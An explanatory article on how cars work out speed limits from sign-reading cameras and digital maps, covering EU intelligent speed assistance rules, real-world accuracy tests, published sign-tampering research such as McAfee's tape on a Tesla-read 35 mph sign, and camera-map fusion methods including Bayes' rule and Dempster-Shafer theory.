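# Checking what a car reads on road signs: maps, navigation data and plausibility tests

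## How a car decides what the speed limit is

Many cars on sale today show the driver the current speed limit, and some use it to set their own speed. The limit comes mainly from a camera that reads road signs and a digital map that stores a limit for each stretch of road. Engineers use the term "sign recognition" for the camera together with the software that finds signs in its video and reports their type and value. Since July 2024, every new car, van, bus and lorry sold in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which shows the limit and either warns a speeding driver or holds the vehicle back (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*, 2025).

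Cameras sometimes misread signs because of rain or because someone has put tape on the sign. Manufacturers therefore add checks, and the errors a check can catch depend on its place in the process that starts with the sign at the roadside and ends with the speed limit shown on the dashboard.

### From the sign to the speed command

As a car approaches a 35 mph sign, a camera behind the windshield, typically near the rear-view mirror, captures the sign (Menon, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, 2026). Software then finds the patches of the image that might be signs and works out what each one shows. *Modular Traffic Signs Recognition Applied to On-Vehicle Real-Time Visual Detection* (Moutarde, Bargeton and colleagues, 2009) describes an early French system that handled each step in a separate module. The system searched each frame for rectangles (American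 signs) or circles (European ones). Inside each candidate, it separated the shapes that might be digits and passed them to a small neural network with ten outputs, one per digit. It computed a confidence score from those outputs and raised the score when the same sign appeared at nearly the same place in the following frames. After two or three such frames, it accepted the reading. Newer systems mostly use deep neural networks that pick signs out of the whole image, but they still have to find the signs and read them.

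A car can read a speed-limit sign before it displays the new limit. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars from recent model years. The three that could read speed-limit signs displayed the new value only when the body of the car was halfway past the sign. This timing is right because the limit starts at the sign, and a car that switched early could speed up too soon. The car therefore has to store the reading until then. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the empty spot, and the display still showed the limit. They called this spatial memorization, meaning that the system keeps a detected sign until the car passes its position, however long that takes.

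The car works out its coordinates by satellite positioning (GNSS, the family that includes GPS and Europe's Galileo), usually with an error of some metres. Its map is a network of line segments, each with attributes such as road class, direction of travel and speed limit. Map matching picks the segment the car is most probably on. Distance alone is a poor guide, because a service road may run ten metres from a motorway, and a flyover may cross a city street at the same coordinates. The software therefore also compares the car's heading with the direction of each nearby segment, and rules out segments the car could not have reached from its last known position. Where tunnels or tall buildings block the satellite signals, the car uses wheel-speed and turn-rate sensors to update the position estimate. If the match is wrong, the car gets the wrong limit even from an accurate map, such as the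 service road's 30 when it is doing 70 on the motorway.

Once the software has identified the road segment, it looks up the stored limit. The map it uses can be quite crude. According to the preamble of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA, a map with the outlines of urban and non-urban areas and the main expressways and motorways could be enough.

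The camera and the map each supply a candidate speed limit, but the driver can only use one. Arbitration is the rule or calculation that picks it, and the regulation's term for the result is the perceived speed limit. Under the preamble, when the two sources differ, a real sign with a number on it should always take precedence over any other information in the vehicle. This is sensible for roadworks but creates a security problem, because a camera that overrules the map will also overrule it when someone has tampered with the sign.

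The perceived speed limit then goes to the display. If the system shows an assumed limit instead, the European Commission's rules require a question mark next to the number. The *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* from IIHS, the American insurers' crash-test institute, distinguishes advisory systems, which warn the driver, from active ones, which stiffen the accelerator or limit power. In some cars the value also feeds adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and a distance to the car ahead. This link matters most for safety because a wrong value changes the car's speed rather than only misinforming a driver who can still look out of the window.

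### Signs with a number and limits without one

An explicit sign shows the limit as a number, on either painted metal or an electronic panel. An implicit limit comes from a town-boundary sign, the sign that opens a motorway, a struck-through number that ends an earlier restriction, or a general rule for that type of road with no sign at all. The European Commission's *Catalogue of road signs* (2021), which lists the signs that testers use for ISA, marks these cases with the letter N instead of a number, meaning the national limit for that class of road. To convert N into kilometres per hour, the system needs the country and the road class, and a sign that ends a restriction shows neither.

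Many speed limits are implicit, meaning that no sign shows the number, so a camera cannot read it. TomTom's *Speed Limit Maps* puts the share at about 60% of all speed limits in Europe, based on the company's internal data. HERE, another map maker, also points to town boundaries and to general road rules that are not signposted. Both companies sell map data that supplies these limits, so the exact share deserves some caution.

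Maps, by contrast, lack temporary limits at roadworks and variable limits on electronic panels because they are compiled in advance, as Moutarde and colleagues observed. Over-the-air updates have shortened the delay since 2009, but a map from last month will still hold the old limit an hour after a road crew puts out a 40 sign. Other limits apply only in the rain, at certain hours or to certain vehicles. The camera may read the number correctly but miss the small plate underneath that restricts it, while the map may hold the condition, but the car needs to know the time or the weather to apply it. Because cameras and maps have complementary gaps, the Commission's regulation describes the combination of camera, GNSS and up-to-date digital maps as the state of the art.

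### How a reading goes wrong

Cars often get the speed limit wrong even when nobody is attacking them. Auto Express reported that in 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for a little over 4,500 miles and recorded whether the car displayed the right limit at each change. The worst car was right at 74.3% of the changes and the best at 90.3%, according to the Institute of Transport Administration's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026). Measured over distance driven, the same two cars scored 91.3% and 98.39%, because long stretches with no change of limit dilute the mistakes. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* identifies them as the MG and the BMW. The scores measure the whole chain, so they can't be used to tell whether the camera, map or arbitration was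 at fault. The problem also affects systems that control the car's speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group found that Tesla's system frequently exceeded speed limits.

The most common camera error is a missed sign. Of the 281 signs in Moutarde and colleagues' French recordings, their system read 250 correctly, missed 29 and gave a wrong value for 2. That test used 2009 software in daylight, but the pattern has lasted. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which the system found only 53.85% of 39 construction-zone signs but assigned no wrong speeds. Its designers had accepted more missed signs to make the detections more reliable, and the misses came mainly from night rain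 and heavy fog. After a missed sign, the car keeps the old limit, which is harmless if the new limit is higher but dangerous if it is lower.

Misreading a digit is rarer and potentially much worse. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of an unaltered 20 sign that a neural network frequently classified as 70.

A camera can read a sign correctly and still give the car the wrong limit. On a motorway, for example, it may pick up the 30 sign on an exit ramp or a limit that applies only to lorries. According to EVKX's *Intelligent Speed Assistance*, the vehicle has to determine whether each sign applies to its lane, vehicle class and direction of travel, and at that time of day. The EU's sign catalogue, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), gives the expected result separately for six vehicle categories.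 To distinguish ordinary limits from truck limits on American signs, Moutarde and colleagues ran a second neural network on the area above the digits.

The remaining errors are caused deliberately, by three types of attack. A hiding attack keeps the system from detecting a real sign, an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there, and an altering attack makes it read a real sign as another value. The research literature has no standard terms for these. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) uses "generative" for appearing attacks and "misclassification" for altering ones, while *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides altering attacks by whether the attacker wants one particular wrong value or any wrong value.

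An attack may not look like one to passers-by. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) excludes objects that people also recognize as the target sign from its definition of an appearing attack. In a user study, only 21% of people took the paper's generated objects for a normal sign. An attack can also be temporary. *The Fluorescent Veil* describes an attacker who switches on an ultraviolet lamp only as one chosen car approaches, so the drivers before and after it see an ordinary sign.

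Attacks that work in the laboratory do not always work on cars on sale. When Wang and colleagues tried published hiding attacks on their four production cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no effect. The other two, both against stop signs on the same car, worked every time. These results give some reassurance about hiding attacks by people with no inside knowledge of the car's software, but not about altering attacks, which the team did not test on the cars.

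### Tape on a 35 mph sign

The security company McAfee described the best-known attack on a production car using an altered sign in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), after spending 18 months on attacks against sign recognition. It is a useful example for testing the checks because the error was simple and reached the speed command. The targets were a Tesla Model S and a Model X, both built in 2016. Both used a camera system with an EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance technology.

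The team began with computed stickers that had fooled a classifier in the laboratory. On a 35 mph sign, these made the Tesla's camera read 85. The researchers then removed stickers to find out how little alteration was needed. A single piece of black electrical tape about two inches long, which extended the middle stroke of the 3, was enough. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not realize it had been altered.

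The misreading also affected the car's speed, because Tesla's cruise control could take its set speed from the detected limit. When the driver engaged it with a double tap of the lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. This seemed possible only with the first version of the feature. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) states that both cars sped up by 50 mph, the difference between the two limits. In McAfee's own account, however, the driver braked well before the car reached 85. Stumpf points out in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (2020) that the test in the published video ends at 50 mph. He adds that the cruise control still responded to traffic ahead, so the tape could not have sent the car into a stationary queue.

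The affected Teslas were built between September 2014 and October 2016, and Stumpf estimated that there were perhaps 50,000 of them. Later Teslas had different hardware and, at the time, apparently did not read speed-limit signs at all. McAfee could not fool a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, but described its testing of that vehicle as very limited. Audi, Mazda, Nissan and other manufacturers had also sold cars with the EyeQ3, but Stumpf found no sign that anyone had run the test on those.

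McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye disputed that this was an attack. In a statement quoted in Beene's *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (2020), the company argued that the same modification could fool a human driver, and that the camera was meant to assist a human, not to support autonomous driving. It said autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone but would also use other sources, such as crowdsourced maps.

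The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a person who misreads the digit can still see the houses and junctions on the street and would hesitate to drive at 85 there. In the 2016 car, nothing between the camera and the cruise control blocked the false value. Mobileye concedes this in its last point by proposing a remedy outside the camera.

Several checks could have caught the misreading of 35 as 85. A comparison with map data would have shown a conflict between the camera's reading and the stored limit. Requiring successive video frames to agree would have helped if the reading had wavered during the approach, though tape on a sign looks much the same from one frame to the next. A plausibility rule could have rejected 85 mph outright, since such limits "aren't exactly routine", as The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) remarks.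 A test of the sign itself could have looked for a strip of added material. A roadside transmitter could have sent the limit by radio, which the tape could not have altered. A map built from the observations of other customers' cars could have recorded the limit of 35 before anyone altered the sign.

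## What EU law requires of speed-limit detection

Two EU laws set out how accurately a new car must detect the speed limit. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the General Safety Regulation, makes intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compulsory. The European Commission's delegated regulation of 2021 adds the technical requirements and tests. The requirement applied to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to nearly all new vehicles from 7 July 2024, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026). A type is a design that an authority approves before the manufacturer sells cars built to it, so the tests examine a sample car rather than every car sold.

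Under the law, a car may get the speed limit from road signs, signals sent by roadside equipment, an electronic map, or a mix of these. The driver must be able to switch the system off and to drive faster than the limit it shows. According to the preamble, the European Commission did not want to require systems to interpret speed-limit information better than an average human driver can.

If the perceived speed limit is too low, the car warns a driver who is doing nothing wrong, or slows down. A car on a 100 km/h road that has detected a limit of 50 will start beeping after three seconds, for at most five seconds at a time. With speed control, it may slow at up to 3 metres per second squared until the driver presses the accelerator harder. If the perceived limit is too high, the system gives no warning. ISA as the law defines it never speeds a car up, so the acceleration in McAfee's test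 came from a cruise-control feature that the law does not require.

### Three tests before approval

In one test, the testers choose at least three explicit signs, including a conventional one and an electronic one, and place them so that the car can detect only one at a time. They drive past each sign in the centre of the lane, faster than the limit shown. The display must show the right value no later than 2.0 seconds after the car passes the sign. In that time, the car travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h.

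Implicit limits have a similar test with the same two-second deadline. The manufacturer can also meet this requirement with results from the third test, a long drive on public roads.

That drive covers 400 km. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways or similar must each make up at least a quarter of it, and at least 15% must be in the dark. The score is a share of distance:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

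Here d_total is the distance over which a sign or a national rule set the limit, and d_correct is the part of that distance over which the car had the right limit. To pass, the car needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each of the three types of road. The testers may stop after 300 km if the score has settled. They agree the route with the manufacturer beforehand, and it need not cross a border. The manufacturer submits documents for the rest of the Union, and these must include an assessment of the map data if the car uses any.

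A pass mark of 90% lets a car show the wrong limit for 40 km out of 400. The size of the error doesn't matter, so a 30 zone displayed as 80 counts the same as one displayed as 40. Short zones have little effect on the result, so missing a 300-metre restriction outside a school lowers the score by only 0.075 percentage points.

The car doesn't have to warn a speeding driver while the display shows a question mark beside an assumed limit, because the warning requirement applies only when the limit is known. Distance driven in this state presumably counts as wrong in the road test, as there is no perceived limit to compare with the real one. A manufacturer therefore can't use the question mark every time two sources disagree.

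The 90% and 80% requirements apply for at least 14 years after the car is built. If the car depends on a map, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years and for a reasonable fee after that. Because maps go out of date, the car's accuracy after seven years may depend on whether its owner pays for updates.

### Why a stored map is not enough

A car could in theory get all its limits from a map, but if that map changed only with periodic updates, the car would fail the test with explicit signs. The test's stated purpose is to make sure that cars recognize temporary signs at roadworks, so the positions of the test signs must not be in the car's map when the test begins. On a public road, the signs must also differ from the ones normally there. A car with only a stored map would keep displaying the usual limit.

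The regulation also accepts real-time information from other vehicles, so a car does not strictly need its own camera. Testers may let other cars drive the same route to supply this information. Some vehicle must still detect the sign, and a manufacturer that wants to rely on other vehicles must show that the arrangement is realistic.

The test makes the preamble's preference for real signs a condition of approval. To pass, a car must accept, within two seconds, a sign that is missing from its map and may contradict the limit stored for that road. A manufacturer therefore can't have the car reject every camera reading that disagrees with the map, even though that would help against tampering. The car can still reject values that make no sense for the road or the country, because the testers have to use signs from the country where they test.

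### What the tests leave out

The requirements apply only to signs in good condition. A sign must have the standard size and design and be in the standard position. It must show no significant fading, bending, cracking or vandalism, and nothing may cover it, including leaves, snow, dirt or a road crew's tape. The car must have a clear view of it for at least one second, with no direct sunlight into the camera and no fog, heavy rain or snow.

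Vandalism is explicitly on this list, so the tests do not measure resistance to altered signs. A car with the same weakness as the 2016 Teslas could pass every test, because a tester who noticed tape on a sign would have grounds to exclude it. The testers also do not put up fake signs to see whether the car ignores them. The only provision on tampering requires the manufacturer to explain in confidence how it prevents simple unauthorized changes to the ISA system and its failure warning. This would cover an owner trying to disable the system, but not someone altering a sign.

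Two reasons support leaving damaged signs out. A test has to be repeatable, and people can damage a sign in so many ways that any selection would be arbitrary. A human driver may also be unable to read a badly vandalized sign, but that reason doesn't apply to an alteration as small as McAfee's tape. Manufacturers may have run their own tests with altered signs, but type approval is not evidence that they did.

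The tests also leave out some ordinary situations. When the national limit depends on the time of day, the weather or whether the car is towing a trailer, the car is allowed to assume the most common case. The test signs appear one at a time, so only the road drive can show whether the car mistakes the limit on a neighbouring slip road for its own.

### Three cars on British roads

Thatcham Research's test, which took more than three weeks, shows that a system's score depends heavily on whether it is based on distance, as in EU law, or on changes of speed limit. Autocar reports that the engineers did not count delays of up to two seconds as errors. The Tesla figures come from Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

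| Car | Correct over distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars would pass the EU's 90% threshold, although British roads are not an official approval test route. Even so, the MG was wrong at about one in four changes of speed limit.

Both figures can be true of the same drive. Suppose a car covers 100 km, the limit changes 40 times, and the car gets 10 of the changes wrong. If each error lasts 0.8 km before the next sign or a map update corrects it, the car displays the wrong limit for 8 km. It then scores 92% by distance and 75% by event (30 of 40 changes). At 80 km/h, each error lasts 36 seconds, which is long enough for cruise control to act on it.

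More generally, if every wrong stretch begins at a missed change, then

(share of distance wrong) / (share of changes wrong) = (average length of an error) / (average distance between changes)

In the example, both sides equal 0.32. The left side is about a third for the MG, a sixth for the BMW and roughly a ninth for the Tesla. The equality is only approximate, because a car can also display a wrong limit where nothing has changed. But these values suggest that the Tesla's errors were fairly frequent and short, while the MG's were frequent and lasted longer. A manufacturer can therefore raise its distance score by correcting errors sooner, without making fewer of them.

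Neither measure reflects the size of an error. The BMW scored best on both, but Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the BMW's errors were much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low. He attributed the Tesla's problems to weaker map data in the countryside and to LED signs.

All three cars also displayed limits that do not legally exist in the UK. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, lists multiple readings of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, which Thatcham wants manufacturers to filter out. The reports give no indication that anyone had tampered with the signs. If normal driving can put 100 mph on the display, these cars either lacked even a simple check on the final value or had one that did not work.

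Combining speed limits from a map with live camera input had not prevented the errors. Euro NCAP, the European body that rates car safety, describes the hybrid MG ZS as using both.

Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars. Thatcham also has an interest in such results, because it uses them in a rating it provides to insurers. But its main point follows from arithmetic and does not depend on the sample. Al-Ani suggested that systems should get at least 90% of changes right. The BMW would have barely met that minimum, and the other two cars would have missed it.

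A stricter EU test might not apply to every new car. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new category for small electric vehicles and planned to freeze their safety standards for ten years. These cars would still need ISA. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) opposes the freeze, arguing that such cars are driven mostly in towns, where the risks to other road users are high.

### The legal position in the UK

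Within the UK, ISA has been mandatory on new cars since 2024 only in Northern Ireland, where the EU rules apply under the Windsor Framework. Awan and Autocar both write that it is mandatory in the UK as a whole, but Great Britain had no such requirement when Thatcham did its test, according to the Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026). The EU adopted the detailed rules after Brexit, and the British government had not copied them.

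On 16 July 2026 the Department for Transport announced that it would mandate 18 safety technologies, including intelligent speed assistance (ISA), for mass-produced vehicles. The government still had to draft the legislation. New vehicle types will have to comply 12 months after it comes into force, rather than the six months first proposed, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026). The consultation named the EU's delegated regulation as the technical requirement for ISA. If the final law keeps that requirement, Britain will adopt the distance-based test that its own safety centre recently criticized.

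Many cars in Great Britain have ISA anyway, because manufacturers tend to use the same software there as in the EU.

### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but their criteria can exceed the legal requirements. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) gives speed assistance 20 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance and scores accuracy by distance and by event. The test route covers at least 2,000 km across three to five countries.

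In this protocol, an event is any change in the real or displayed limit. If a car displays a false limit of 30, that counts as an error even though the real limit has not changed. A car also earns credit for correctly ignoring a sign that applies only in snow or only to other vehicles. This makes the measure better at exposing false readings, including any caused by a fake sign, than a simple count of missed changes. However, this protocol does not call for fake signs either.

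The pass marks are less impressive. A car gets two points for scoring more than 80% by distance and another two for more than 80% by event, with a 10% allowance on the event score. The distance mark is lower than the EU's 90%, but it covers every kind of limit, including the conditional ones that EU law lets a car ignore. At least 60% of the driving in each country must be on highways, where limits change less often, which will tend to inflate the distance score.

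Cars earn further points for handling harder cases, with up to two points for conditional limits, such as those for rain or certain hours, and half a point each for implicit limits and electronic signs. A car that receives new speed-limit data over the air at least quarterly gets one point, and a car that streams the data continuously while driving gets two. The EU requires at least one update a year.

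The largest single award, eight points, goes to adaptive cruise control that takes its set speed from the detected limit. That is twice as many points as accuracy earns. Driver confirmation is optional. When the limit rises, the car must start speeding up to the new value if traffic allows. This is convenient, and it helps drivers keep to the law when the detected limit is correct. But a piece of tape made a Tesla accelerate through this same function, and a manufacturer can earn all eight points without showing that its car would resist an altered sign.

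In *Euro NCAP* (2026), ETSC welcomes the move from the test track to real roads because ISA is only as effective as its speed-limit information is reliable. Both cars that Autocar looked up were rated "adequate" for speed assistance under the older procedure, including the MG that got a quarter of its speed-limit changes wrong.

### Limits in assisted driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets separate rules for driver control assistance systems, which steer the car and control its speed continuously under the driver's supervision. Under its original text, which entered into force in September 2024, the system "shall aim to determine" the speed limit for the lane it is in. The regulation uses "aim to" for things a system should generally do but may not always manage. It sets no accuracy percentage comparable to the EU's 90%.

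If the car detects a limit below its current maximum speed, the regulation requires it to lower that maximum automatically, although the manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject each change first. In most cases where the limit rises, the manufacturer decides what the car does, documents it and demonstrates it to the approval authority. The driver must remain able to control any change of speed. If the car falsely detects a low limit on a motorway, the driver may therefore have to intervene before the car behind gets too close.

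The system also may not assist at speeds above the highest limit in the country where the car is driving. In a country with a maximum of 130 km/h, this would stop the system from acting on a reading of 180, but not on a reading of 80 on a street with a limit of 30. Drivers may not set a standing offset above the detected limit either, whereas Euro NCAP allows one of up to 10 km/h for its speed control functions.

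The reliability of sign recognition came up when governments negotiated these rules. At a UN working party in September 2023, the carmakers' international association argued that drivers should decide on the speed, partly because systems misdetect limits, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. ETSC saw no justification for letting drivers set a higher speed and wanted the systems to enforce the limits they detected, though it would accept an override with the accelerator. The working party noted ETSC's position but left the decision to drivers. The carmakers had a commercial reason to prefer this, but their technical argument was sound, because a system that enforced detected limits would also enforce the ones it misread.

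### Drivers who switch it off

Checking the speed limit doesn't help if the driver has turned the system off. EU law requires ISA to turn back on every time the car starts, so drivers who dislike it have to disable it on each journey. In a January 2025 survey of 1,561 UK car owners by Which?, the British consumer organization, 46% of those with speed assistance said they turned it off at least some of the time. One owner complained that her Hyundai gave the limit as 80 mph in a 30 mph zone.

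Thatcham blames inaccuracy for drivers switching the function off. The survey supports that only in part, since most of those who switched it off said they didn't need it. The type of warning may also matter. According to FERSI (2022), the forum of European road-safety research institutes, ETSC had warned, based on tests it had commissioned, that drivers found audible alerts irritating and would probably disable them. The Commission allowed audible alerts anyway.

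Truck drivers seem more tolerant. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truck drivers. Only 16% named ISA as a system they did not use regularly, while 56% named lane keeping, trans.info reports. Drivers can also dislike the alerts and still support the law. In a survey of more than 2,000 drivers by the road-safety charity Brake, 67% wanted ISA to be mandatory on all new vehicles.

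Better figures should exist, because Article 4 of the delegated regulation requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance drivers have ISA switched on, and how often they observe or override the perceived limit. National authorities had to pass the combined figures to the Commission on 7 July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. The Commission does not appear to have published any of them. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* complains more broadly that the European public learns little about how driver assistance performs on the road.

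Even if the Commission released the Article 4 data, they would be of little use for measuring accuracy. A driver who overrides a limit of 50 may be speeding, or may be on a road with a limit of 80 where the car has misread a sign, and the figures would look the same in both cases. Someone would have to record the true limit at the same spot to tell them apart, as Thatcham did on its drives.

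## Choosing between the camera and the map

A car passes a roadworks sign showing 50 on a road that its map lists as 80. The dashboard shows only one limit, so the software has to choose between them. Its arbitration rule determines whether the car slows down for the roadworks and whether a piece of tape on a sign can make the car set its cruise control to 85 mph.

The European Commission's rules favour real signs but otherwise leave the method to the manufacturer.

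### What the software has to go on

The camera supplies the value on the sign and a confidence score. The software also tracks how long ago the car passed the sign, because the camera may miss the sign that ends the limit. After one minute at 80 km/h, the last sign is 1.3 km behind the car, and the car may have passed a junction since then.

The map supplies the stored limit. The software has the date of the map data and can estimate how certain the car's position is. The type of road suggests a rough range for the limit, since 30 is unusual on a motorway and 80 on a residential street.

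Some limits, such as those in school zones, also depend on the time of day. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a 100-day Australian test of Tesla's driving system in which testers had to intervene at such limits more than 90% of the time. Once, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after school hours.

A typical system repeats these steps as the car moves:

1. Drop any sign meant for another lane, vehicle class or time of day, and any sign whose effect has ended.
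2. Look up the limit for the matched road segment, and drop it if the match is too uncertain.
3. If the sign and the map agree, or only one of them is left, use that value.
4. If they disagree, apply the rule for conflicts.
5. If nothing is left, show no limit, or an assumed one with a question mark.

Designs differ mainly in how they settle a conflict.

### A fixed order of priority

The simplest rule is to use the sign if the car has read one recently and the map otherwise. At the roadworks, the car switches to 50 as it passes the sign and ignores the 80 in its map. It keeps the 50 until it reads another sign. If it first turns into another road or drives a set time or distance, it goes back to the map.

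Engineers like this rule because they can predict what the car will do and test it. But it is hard to decide how far past a sign the car should keep using its limit. Suppose the roadworks are 3 km long and the car drops the sign's limit after 2 km. If it misses the repeater sign, it will return to 80 km/h for the last kilometre, while workers are still beside the lane. If it keeps the limit for 10 km instead and misses the sign that ends the restriction, it will stay at 50 km/h for 7 km after the roadworks end.

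A fixed order also takes no account of the quality of the evidence. Once a camera reading passes the confidence threshold, it overrides the map, whether the sign was blurred or sharp and whether the map is a week or five years old.

### Weighing the sources with Bayes' rule

Probabilistic fusion uses the error rates of both sources to calculate how likely each limit is. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a limit L when the camera reads c and the map holds m:

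P(L | c, m) = P(c | L) × P(m | L) × P(L) / Σₖ P(c | k) × P(m | k) × P(k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible limits k. P(L) is the probability of the limit before the car uses either source, and can be based on the type of road. Multiplying P(c | L) by P(m | L) assumes that the camera and the map make their mistakes independently.

Suppose the camera reads 80, the map lists 50, and the real limit must be one or the other. The camera reads a real 80 correctly 89% of the time and misreads a 50 as 80 only 1% of the time, close to the overall rates of correct and wrong readings that Moutarde and colleagues measured. The map lists the right limit on 95% of roads and the other one on 5%. If both limits are equally likely beforehand, 80 gets a weight of 0.89 × 0.05 = 0.0445 and 50 gets 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, so the probability of 80 is 82%. The camera's reading is more likely to be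 right because misreadings are rarer than map errors in this example, so no rule favouring signs is needed.

The type of road can reverse the result. If only one in ten roads of that type has a limit of 80, the probability of 80 drops to 34%, so the car uses the map's limit instead.

Tampering makes the calculation wrong because the 1% comes from ordinary signs. If someone has altered a 50 sign so that the camera reads it as 80 nine times out of ten, the correct probability of 80 is about 5%. The software still uses the 1%, so it calculates 82%.

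### Dempster-Shafer theory

With Bayes' rule, a source must divide all its probability among particular speed limits. If the camera gives 80 a probability of 70%, the other 30% must go to 50, 60 and the other limits, even if nothing in the image suggests any of them. Dempster-Shafer theory lets a source assign part of its weight, called mass, to "unknown", meaning that any limit is possible.

Early research on combining maps with sign recognition relied heavily on this theory. *Joint Interpretation of On-Board Vision and Static GPS Cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) cites three papers from 2008 and 2009 and describes all of them as using it. In those designs, the camera and map outputs determine the mass of each candidate limit. The system then picks the limit with the highest plausibility, which is the total mass that does not contradict it.

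Dempster's rule combines the masses of two sources, m₁ and m₂:

m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

K = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all B and C that do not overlap

A, B and C are sets of possible limits. A set can contain one limit or, for "unknown", all of them. K measures the conflict between the sources.

Take a camera that puts 0.7 on 80 and 0.3 on "unknown", and a map that puts 0.6 on 50 and 0.4 on "unknown". Multiplying each pair of masses gives:

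| | Map: 50 (0.6) | Map: unknown (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: 80 (0.7) | conflict, 0.42 | 80, 0.28 |
| Camera: unknown (0.3) | 50, 0.18 | unknown, 0.12 |

The limit can't be both 80 and 50, so the rule discards the 0.42 and divides the rest by 0.58 to make it add up to 1 again. This gives 0.48 for 80, 0.31 for 50 and 0.21 for "unknown". The plausibility of 80 is 0.48 + 0.21 = 0.69, against 0.52 for 50, so the car displays 80.

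The result depends on how much the engineers trust the map. With the camera unchanged, these are the outcomes for different map masses:

| Map's mass on 50 | Result for 80 | Result for 50 | Unknown | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | tie |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 50 |

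The result switches at 0.7 because that is the camera's mass. If the camera assigns mass c to one limit and the map assigns mass m to another, the combined masses are in the ratio c(1 − m) to m(1 − c), so the camera's limit comes out ahead exactly when c is greater than m. In a plain conflict between two sources, the theory therefore favours the source the engineers chose to trust more.

That trust can at least change with circumstances. Engineers can multiply a source's mass by a reliability factor and move the remainder to "unknown". Suppose a new map has a mass of 0.8, enough for the system to choose the map's limit of 50 over the camera's 80. If the map's reliability factor drops to 0.75 as the data age, its mass falls to 0.6 and the system chooses 80. Engineers can reduce the map's mass in the same way when the car's position is uncertain.

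Bayes' rule would pick the same limit here. If we treat the same numbers as likelihoods and allow only two limits, 80 gets 61% and 50 gets 39%, the same ratio as 0.48 to 0.31. Dempster-Shafer theory has the advantage of also measuring how much remains unknown and how strongly the sources disagree. When K is high, a car could show a question mark or leave the cruise control setting unchanged.

Ignoring K can produce absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose the camera assigns a mass of 0.99 to 80 and 0.01 to 60, while the map assigns 0.99 to 50 and 0.01 to 60. The two sources overlap only at 60, so Dempster's rule gives 60 the entire mass, although each source gave it only 0.01. K is 0.9999 in this case, which is a reason to distrust the result.

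### Following the car's path

Bargeton and colleagues rejected this kind of weighing, even though one of them, Fawzi Nashashibi, had co-written one of the earlier Dempster-Shafer papers. They did so because of a case they met in road tests, in which a car leaves a road with a limit of 80 by an exit with a limit of 50. The camera reads the 80 sign on the left, which applies only to the main road. The map also supplies 80, because the car's estimated position is still on the main road.

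Fusion makes this error worse. With the masses from the example above, a camera with 0.7 on 80 and a map with 0.6 on 80 give a combined mass of 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. The wrong limit now has a higher mass than either source gave it alone, and there is no conflict between the sources for the software to detect.

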